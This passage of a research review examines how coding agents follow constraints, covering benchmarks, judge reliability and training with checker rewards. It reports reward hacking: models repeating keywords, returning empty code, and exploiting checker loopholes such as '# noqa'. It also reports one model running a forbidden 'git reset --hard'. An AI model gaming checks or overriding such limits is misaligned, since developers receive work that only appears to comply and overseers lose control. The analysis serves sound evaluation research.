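A language model also sorted 20,726 failures by probable cause. It attributed 38% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 22% to the agent putting another goal first, and 5% to a lack of ability. These labels are only guesses from the record.

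### Does it matter where a rule appears?

Average scores on Harness-IF range from 83.1% for rules in tool descriptions to 54.5% for rules in user messages. But Huang and colleagues put different rules in different places, and every rule scored in a user message went against the models' default behavior. The averages therefore can't show that a rule works better in a tool description.

Across all tasks in MTAC-IFBench, compliance with the policy file declined less over a conversation than compliance with user messages. The two sources contain different constraints, so Wen and colleagues took 30 tasks and moved the policy file's constraints to the system prompt or the first user message. Compliance was usually highest when the constraints stayed in the policy file, and the other two places gave results similar to each other. This supports the common advice to put lasting rules in that file,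 though 30 tasks is a small sample.

Wen and colleagues found that changing a constraint during a conversation led to lower compliance than adding a new one. They suggest that the old constraint, which is still in the conversation, interferes with its replacement.

The wording of a policy could also matter. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tests wording alone by inserting the same policy, written in four different styles, into the policy files of 86 tasks. A similar test that moved one policy between places, on a larger set of tasks, would show how much placement matters.

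### How much the harness changes the score

In OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 fully complied on 28% of tasks under the Claude Code harness, 20% under Kilo and 40% under Droid. These differences could come from the tasks, because Ding and colleagues did not use the same ones in each harness. Their averages imply that about four-fifths of the tasks used Claude Code and only about 13 tasks used Droid.

The other two comparisons are fairer because they use the same tasks. In MTAC-IFBench, six of eight models had a higher per-constraint rate under Claude Code than under OpenCode, but the largest difference was 6.3 points. GLM-5.2's per-constraint rate fell from 80.4% to 76.8%, and its all-constraint rate fell from 12.7% to 6.7%.

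In ANCHOR, the effect depended much more on the model:

| Model | OpenCode | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 60.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.9% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.6% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 35.7% | 50.4% |

The median difference across the nine models was about 5 points, and neither harness was consistently better. GPT-5.4-Mini also solved fewer tasks under Cline, so it may have had a general problem with that harness. Zhu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A harness combines prompts, tools and a way of managing context, and none of these comparisons separates their effects. Anyone reporting an agent's benchmark results therefore needs to name the harness as well as the model.

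### Solved tasks that still break constraints

ANCHOR measures most directly how often this happens. For each of the 18 combinations of model and harness with detailed results, only 1.2% to 13.8% of solved tasks passed every item on the checklist, so at least 86% of the solutions broke a constraint or failed a relation. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of tasks and passed the whole checklist on 19.0%. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many tasks it did both on, but these figures imply that at least 56% of its solutions failed one or more items.

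These rates are much higher than in SWE-Gate, where 34% of working repairs violated a constraint. The main reason may be that an ANCHOR task has about eight constraints instead of one. Many of the failures may also be minor, since a missing line in the report counts as much as a broken public interface.

Agents satisfied every checklist item almost as often on tasks they failed to solve as on tasks they solved, with an average difference of only 1.7 percentage points. Some unsolved tasks may have passed the checklist because an agent that changes very little also breaks few prohibitions.

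Adding the constraints had little effect on whether agents solved the tasks. Across the 14 combinations in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, the change in the share of solved tasks ranged from −4.1 to +4.5 percentage points and averaged +0.7. Dente and colleagues found a much larger drop, but their constraints often made the program itself bigger, whereas ANCHOR's mostly govern how an agent makes a fix. Agents may also have kept their success rate up by ignoring constraints that made the tasks harder.

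The other suites provide less information about solved tasks. The OctoBench abstract describes a gap between solving tasks and following rules, but Ding and colleagues report no separate score for solving tasks. In MTAC-IFBench, Claude Opus 4.6 delivered every required function in 37% of projects and satisfied every constraint in 8.7% of turns. Because one figure is a share of projects and the other a share of turns, they don't show how many fully working projects broke a rule.

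### Judging from a record of the agent's work

A judge of a long record has to find the relevant steps, put them in order and compare what the agent did with what it said it did. Zhu and colleagues had five engineers label 480 items and found that ANCHOR's judge agreed with the majority on 89.4%. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for items that simple rules could verify but 0.69 for order and priority. In the main kinds of disagreement, the judge was too lenient:

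- It accepted partial compliance, such as a report that listed the changed files but left out the test results (41% of disagreements).
- It accepted the right actions in the wrong order (27%).
- It gave credit when the agent mentioned a constraint in its report but hadn't acted on it (19%).

ANCHOR's published scores for workflow and reporting may therefore be slightly too high, even though they are already its lowest.

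Harness-IF has a more serious problem with the reliability of its scores. GPT-5.2 was involved in about 87% of its verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200, both judges gave a usable verdict on only 116, and they agreed on 62% of those, which is little better than chance (kappa = 0.16). A model's score on the same task also differed by an average of 15.6 points across three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models overall. The order of neighboring models therefore means very little.

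Replacing one of OctoBench's three judges with another never moved a model by more than one place in the rankings, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Gemini 3 Pro ranked itself higher than the other judges did. The judges may still have disagreed about many individual checks, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

The judge in MTAC-IFBench is a coding agent, and it agreed with people on 92% of the constraints they examined. It can open the project and run commands, for example to rerun a linter on the current code. However, the record it receives leaves out the results of the tested agent's commands, so it may be unable to verify what a test printed before a later edit.

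### Rules that never apply

Harness-IF, like OctoBench, leaves conditional rules that never applied out of the score, while ANCHOR can count them as passes.

If rules that are never triggered don't count, an agent could improve its score by avoiding work that triggers difficult ones. It can also be hard to judge whether a rule applied. In Harness-IF's comparison of two judges, 84 of the 200 verdicts were unusable because at least one judge found no opportunity to apply the rule, lacked evidence or returned an error.

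A missing file creates a similar problem because it can make several rules impossible to check. Huang and colleagues count only the most serious failure and treat the rest as not applicable. They also drop a rule if at least half of the agents fail to produce the file it concerns, which may hide a common weakness. Wen and colleagues instead require their judge to fail any constraint that it can't verify because a more basic requirement is broken, so an agent can lose several points for a single mistake.

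### When instructions conflict

OctoBench's main tasks contain no deliberate conflicts, but Ding and colleagues built 32 more tasks in which two sources of instructions contradict each other. All eight models followed the policy file less often than the system prompt or the user. When the user contradicted the system prompt, individual models followed the system prompt between 36% and 60% of the time.

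In one of these conflicts, the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, which can destroy work, and the user asked for it. Six models always refused. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, explained the restriction and suggested safer commands. GLM-4.6 checked the state of the repository and suggested backups, but then ran the forbidden command every time. A judge that credited the precautions would miss the violation.

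Huang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on nine older models and found a different order of influence. System prompts, policy files and user messages had equal influence overall, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. They swapped the two conflicting rules between places so that a tendency to follow one rule more often could not consistently favor one place. In OctoBench's conflicts, both a rule's content and its place may have affected which rule the models followed. Huang and colleagues used only four pairs of conflicting style rules, however, and their result may not hold for dangerous commands.

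Neither experiment specifies which instruction the agent should have followed. ANCHOR does, because the user states the priority. But under its strictest score, an agent that correctly gives up the less important constraint passes the PRIORITY relation and still fails the constraint it gave up, so the task can't count as fully compliant. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest marking such constraints as overridden, which would require a new scoring rule.

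## Training on constraint-annotated code and whether the gains transfer

Several teams have trained models on programming examples with constraints, and scores usually rise on the benchmark they use afterwards. A developer benefits only if the improvement transfers, meaning that it carries over to cases the training data didn't cover. Those cases can be more or less distant from the training data:

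- new programming tasks with familiar types of constraint, such as a line limit on a program the model has never written
- new types of constraint, such as a docstring format after training only on names and loops
- new settings, such as a long conversation or an agent's work in a repository

Training must also preserve functional correctness, because a model that learns to obey constraints by writing broken programs is no more useful than before.

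### Forward and backward data

Yang and colleagues made a training set, IFEvalCode-Instruct, to go with their benchmark. They generated the examples with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then fine-tuned the same model on them to produce ControlledCoder.

Their forward method starts with the constraints:

1. Take a document about code from the web and choose some constraint types from a fixed pool.
2. Have the model write a new question, inspired by the document, that includes those constraints.
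3. Have it write an answer and two tests, one for functional correctness and one for compliance.
4. Keep the example only if the answer passes both tests.

The backward method starts with the code:

1. Have the model write a question and an answer.
2. Have it list constraints that the answer already satisfies, and add them to the question.
3. Have it write the same two tests, and use them to verify the example.

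Suppose the model writes a nine-line function that uses a dictionary. The backward method could turn this into a question that requires a dictionary and at most ten lines. Such constraints are easy to satisfy together, since a program that does so already exists. But they describe what the model did without being asked, so they give it little practice in writing code it wouldn't produce by default. Forward examples can require something unusual, although the filter discards any the model couldn't answer. Both methods also depend on tests that the model wrote itself.

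Yang and colleagues added the data in stages and report these averages for the English questions:

| Training data | Functionally correct | All constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 20.7% |
| Forward | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Forward and backward | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| Both, second round | 40.3% | 34.2% |
| Both, third round | 40.5% | 33.2% |

Every run that uses backward data adds it to forward data, so the backward data may have helped just by making the training set larger. No run uses the same amount of ordinary programming data for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraints.

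As noted earlier, the 34.2% should probably be 28.6%. ControlledCoder's correctness scores average to the printed 40.3%, and the untrained model's compliance scores also match their printed average, so the error seems confined to one figure. Compliance also rose in Chinese, from 22.0% to 28.6%, and that average is correct. On these figures, training raised compliance by about 8 points in English and 7 in Chinese, and raised correctness more, by 10 and 12.5 points.

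The correction also casts doubt on the rest of the compliance column. If the second round ended at 28.6%, below the first round's 30.4%, then either the second round lowered compliance or the other figures are also too high. ControlledCoder's Python and Java scores also don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of the set the other models answered.

The largest compliance gains on the English questions were in PHP, from 16% to 30%, and Shell, from 39% to 52%. Qwen3-32B, a newer model without this training, reached 28% in PHP and 52% in Shell. The paper's main results for ControlledCoder cover only IFEvalCode, so they show that the gains transfer to new tasks but not whether they transfer to other benchmarks.

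### Fine-tuning on single prompts

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment for CodeIF-Bench. They took about 800 Python tasks from the MBPP training set and from DevEval repositories that the benchmark doesn't use. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each task to include an added requirement and wrote a model answer, which gave 6,500 single-turn examples. Two small models trained on them had these pass rates on the simple tasks:

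| Model | No constraint | One constraint with the task | One constraint a turn later | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 45.7% → 52.8% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 36.9% → 35.4% | 19.3% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 38.6% → 39.8% | 35.4% → 38.7% | 29.3% → 32.6% | 18.1% → 18.1% |

Neither model improved over several turns. Qwen-Coder gained 5.2 points with one constraint in the prompt, but 7.1 points with none. CodeIF-Bench uses a joint score, so better programming alone could explain Qwen-Coder's improvement. Adding a constraint cut Qwen-Coder's pass rate to 84% of its unconstrained value before training and to 82% after.

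DeepSeek-Coder's results are better evidence that models can learn to follow constraints. After training, its pass rate with a constraint rose from 92% to 97% of its rate without one. The paper lists the model's one-constraint gain as 0.5 points, but the scores differ by 3.3 points. The benchmark has only 70 simple tasks, so small changes like these could also be due to chance.

The training examples seem to use the same kinds of requirement as the benchmark. The one example that Wang and colleagues publish requires code to handle edge cases and invalid inputs, as some of the benchmark's strategies also do. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new tasks and settings but not to new types of constraint.

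### Unfamiliar constraints in ordinary text

The best evidence on new constraint types comes from prose tasks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that don't appear among IFEval's 25. One requires two declarative sentences for every question. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

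Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints instead of learning a general skill. That is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap reflects difficulty. A cleaner experiment changed only the numbers in the constraints between training and testing. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

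Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types to widen what models learn, and trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, checkers score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model trained on the 29 new types and IFEval's 25. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

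| | IFEval (types used in training) | IFBench (new types) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from checkers and a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With checkers alone, the model improved by 19 points on constraint types it had not been trained on. Training on prompts with several constraints helped more than training on prompts with one. Models did best when trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints, although IFBench prompts contain at most two. Removing all letter-case constraints or all format constraints from training barely lowered the IFEval score, so training on other categories seems to have covered them. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered it more.

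The training method mattered less for new constraint types than for familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, which tests the familiar types, but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, which tests the new ones. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the smaller gap could easily be chance.

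They also tested whether training carries over to a follow-up request, where the model must rewrite an earlier answer to satisfy a new constraint. On IFBench's follow-ups, a Qwen model trained only on single prompts scored 71.7%, one trained only on follow-ups scored 68.6%, and one trained on both scored 72.9%. Training on single prompts did no worse than training on follow-ups. But without a score from before training, the size of any gain is unknown. One follow-up is also a much easier test than CodeIF-Bench's longer conversations.

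Other work on prose also reports transfer. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes gains on five benchmarks outside the training domain, including some for agents and multi-turn conversations. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on constraints that code can verify and found that instruction following improved without a loss of general performance. Neither result shows what would happen with constraints on programs, which also have to run.

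### Rewarding constraints on code

In *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with checkers for constraints on code. Their system, IFCodeEvolve, starts with 1,565 Python problems and 27 constraint templates, each with a checker based on syntax trees.

The system adds constraints to a problem one at a time, and a language model edits the current solution to satisfy each new constraint as well. The system accepts the constraint only if the edited program passes the unit tests and every checker, so a working solution always exists. If the model being trained can still solve the problem, the system adds another constraint. After each round, the system trains the model on the new problems, then merges pairs of templates that are hard together and tightens those that have become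 too easy.

The reward for an answer is

$$r = f + a + 2fa$$

Here f is 1 if the program passes the unit tests and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of constraints it satisfies. A program that passes the unit tests and satisfies three of four constraints earns 1 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.25. One that satisfies three of four constraints but fails the unit tests earns only 0.75.

The table shows how often each model met all the constraints on the Python tasks of two existing suites, before and after training, as judged by a language model. The two smallest models went through three rounds of training. The larger models trained on 4,241 problems built while training Seed-Coder-8B.

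| Model | IFEvalCode | CodeIF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.0% → 61.4% | 7.2% → 30.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 46.7% → 61.0% | 15.2% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.9% → 65.7% | 13.5% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.6% → 71.0% | 25.0% → 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.7% | 66.7% |

Huang, Chen and colleagues say the trained 32-billion-parameter model is on a par with the best proprietary models. It narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CodeIF, but on IFEvalCode it scored below all six proprietary models they tested.

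These gains are far larger than ControlledCoder's, but the two sets of gains can't be compared directly. The judge passed the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on 57.6% of IFEvalCode's Python questions, while the benchmark's own checkers passed it on about 34%.

Much of the improvement also disappears when the program has to work. On IFEvalCode, the share of Seed-Coder's answers that were both correct and fully compliant rose only from 29.0% to 31.4%, while its compliance rose by 14 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share rose more, from 15.2% to 25.7%, but its compliance rose by 33 points. The share of Seed-Coder's compliant programs that worked fell from 62% to 52% after training. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute Seed-Coder's small joint gain to a strong baseline that left limited room for growth, which is hard to accept when more than two-thirds of its answers are still incorrect or not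 fully compliant.

Many of the constraints in IFEvalCode and CodeIF were already familiar to the models, although the problems were new. IFCodeEvolve borrows its template format from CodeIF, and both cover naming styles, banned loops and required classes. A check for leaked text found no shared runs of 13 words, which rules out copied questions but not familiar constraint types. Adding new templates during training made no consistent difference. Without this step, Seed-Coder scored about the same on IFEvalCode and lower on CodeIF, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored higher on CodeIF.

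Some of the training problems are also strange. One tightened constraint requires every variable name to contain a digit. Another problem requires a global variable called `palindrome_check_enabled`, which the reference solution sets to true and then checks. The system looks for constraints that the model fails to meet, whether or not a developer would want them.

### Full or partial credit

IFCodeEvolve gives a program credit for following the constraints even if it doesn't work. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tried withholding all credit from programs that fail the unit tests, and this version did worst. They attribute the poor result to a lack of useful feedback early in training, when few programs pass.

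Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also found that partial credit worked better than a pass-or-fail reward. A verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for all inputs, and the reward counts how many of the necessary proof steps succeed. The share of verified programs on held-out DafnyBench tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A formal specification leaves much less room for misreading than a constraint in English, so this is close to a best case for using checkers as rewards.

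*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a general-purpose model, gives no partial credit in its instruction-following stage, where an answer earns a positive reward only if it meets every condition. *VerIF* (2025) combines checkers with a language model judge to handle constraints that no program can verify. This lets a model practice on a wider range of constraints, but the model can learn to exploit any systematic mistake the judge makes.

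### Gaming the checker

Training against a checker can teach a model to satisfy the checker instead of the user, which researchers call reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from prose, where the prompt combined a math problem about flower prices with constraints on length, highlighting and keywords. The trained model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and didn't solve the problem.

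To address this, they added a preference model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. An answer that satisfied a constraint earned a bonus if the preference model rated it highly and a penalty if not. This restored most of the lost quality on AlpacaEval 2, as the table above shows. The paper calls the loss in instruction following slight, but the score on the new constraint types fell from 44.6 to 30, which erased about three-quarters of the gain from transfer. The run with the preference model may also have been shorter, which would explain part of the drop.

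In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the same problem with different training data. Their prompts specify a document's outline and attach constraints to particular sections, so the main task counts too. They report much less reward hacking than with Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints.

Unit tests offer a more direct defense for code. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded programs in which automatic analysis found no security or maintainability defects. The prompts did not state these rules, so the study measures learned habits more than instruction following. In early experiments with only this reward, the model learned to return empty code or just comments, which contain no defects. The next table compares rewards on held-out programming problems. "Clean" means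 that MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations, found no issues.

| Reward | 0.5 billion parameters: correct, clean, both | 7 billion parameters: correct, clean, both |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.7%, 21.8%, 5.0% | 59.0%, 15.8%, 10.8% |
| Unit tests only | 25.1%, 17.3%, 7.5% | 66.7%, 15.0%, 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 4.4%, 99.8%, 4.4% | 56.5%, 94.4%, 54.1% |
| Both | 30.6%, 95.6%, 29.1% | 66.7%, 92.3%, 62.0% |

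The smaller model lost almost all its correctness when trained to satisfy MyPy, while the larger one lost little. When trained with both rewards, neither model lost any correctness. Simply asking the larger model for maintainable code raised its share of clean programs only to 23.1%. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) similarly found that a model trained with an added code-quality reward was at least as correct as one trained without it.

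Unit tests don't stop a model from exploiting the wording of a rule. Like the earlier checker for if statements, IFCodeEvolve's published checker for the number of if-else statements misses conditional expressions, so a model can use them to stay under the limit. SWE-IF's checkers have the `# noqa` loophole described earlier. Zhong and colleagues present these checkers as a scalable source of rewards, but their experiments only evaluate existing models. Anyone who trains on them should first close that loophole.

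Shortcuts can be less obvious than an empty file. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve model-written code, cites a finding that penalties from static analysis alone push small models towards shorter programs. A shorter program has fewer lines for a linter to flag, so its score can improve even if the model has learned nothing about style.

### What a convincing test would need

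A test of transfer should hold out whole types of constraint, not just tasks. It should grade the answers with checks that the reward didn't use, and report how many answers are both correct and compliant before and after training. It also needs a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary code, because ControlledCoder and Qwen-Coder both improved at coding in general. None of the studies in this table does all of this for code.

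| Study | New tasks | New constraint types | New settings | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gain | Not tested separately | Not tested | Rose |
| Wang and colleagues | Gain | Not tested separately | No gain over several turns | Rose |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Gain | Many types overlap | Not tested | Joint score rose by 2 and 10 points |
| Yao and colleagues | Gain | Same rules as in training | Not tested | Rose with both rewards |
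| Pyatkin and colleagues, prose only | Gain | Gain | One follow-up, no starting score | General answer quality fell |

Pyatkin and colleagues come closest to testing this transfer, but their constraints apply to text. Researchers could use the same design for code by training a model on VeriCode's style and logic constraints, with unit tests in the reward, and then testing it on documentation constraints it was not trained on. Running the trained model on ANCHOR or MTAC-IFBench would show whether it still follows constraints when working in a repository, where many of them apply to the agent's actions and cannot be checked by a linter.
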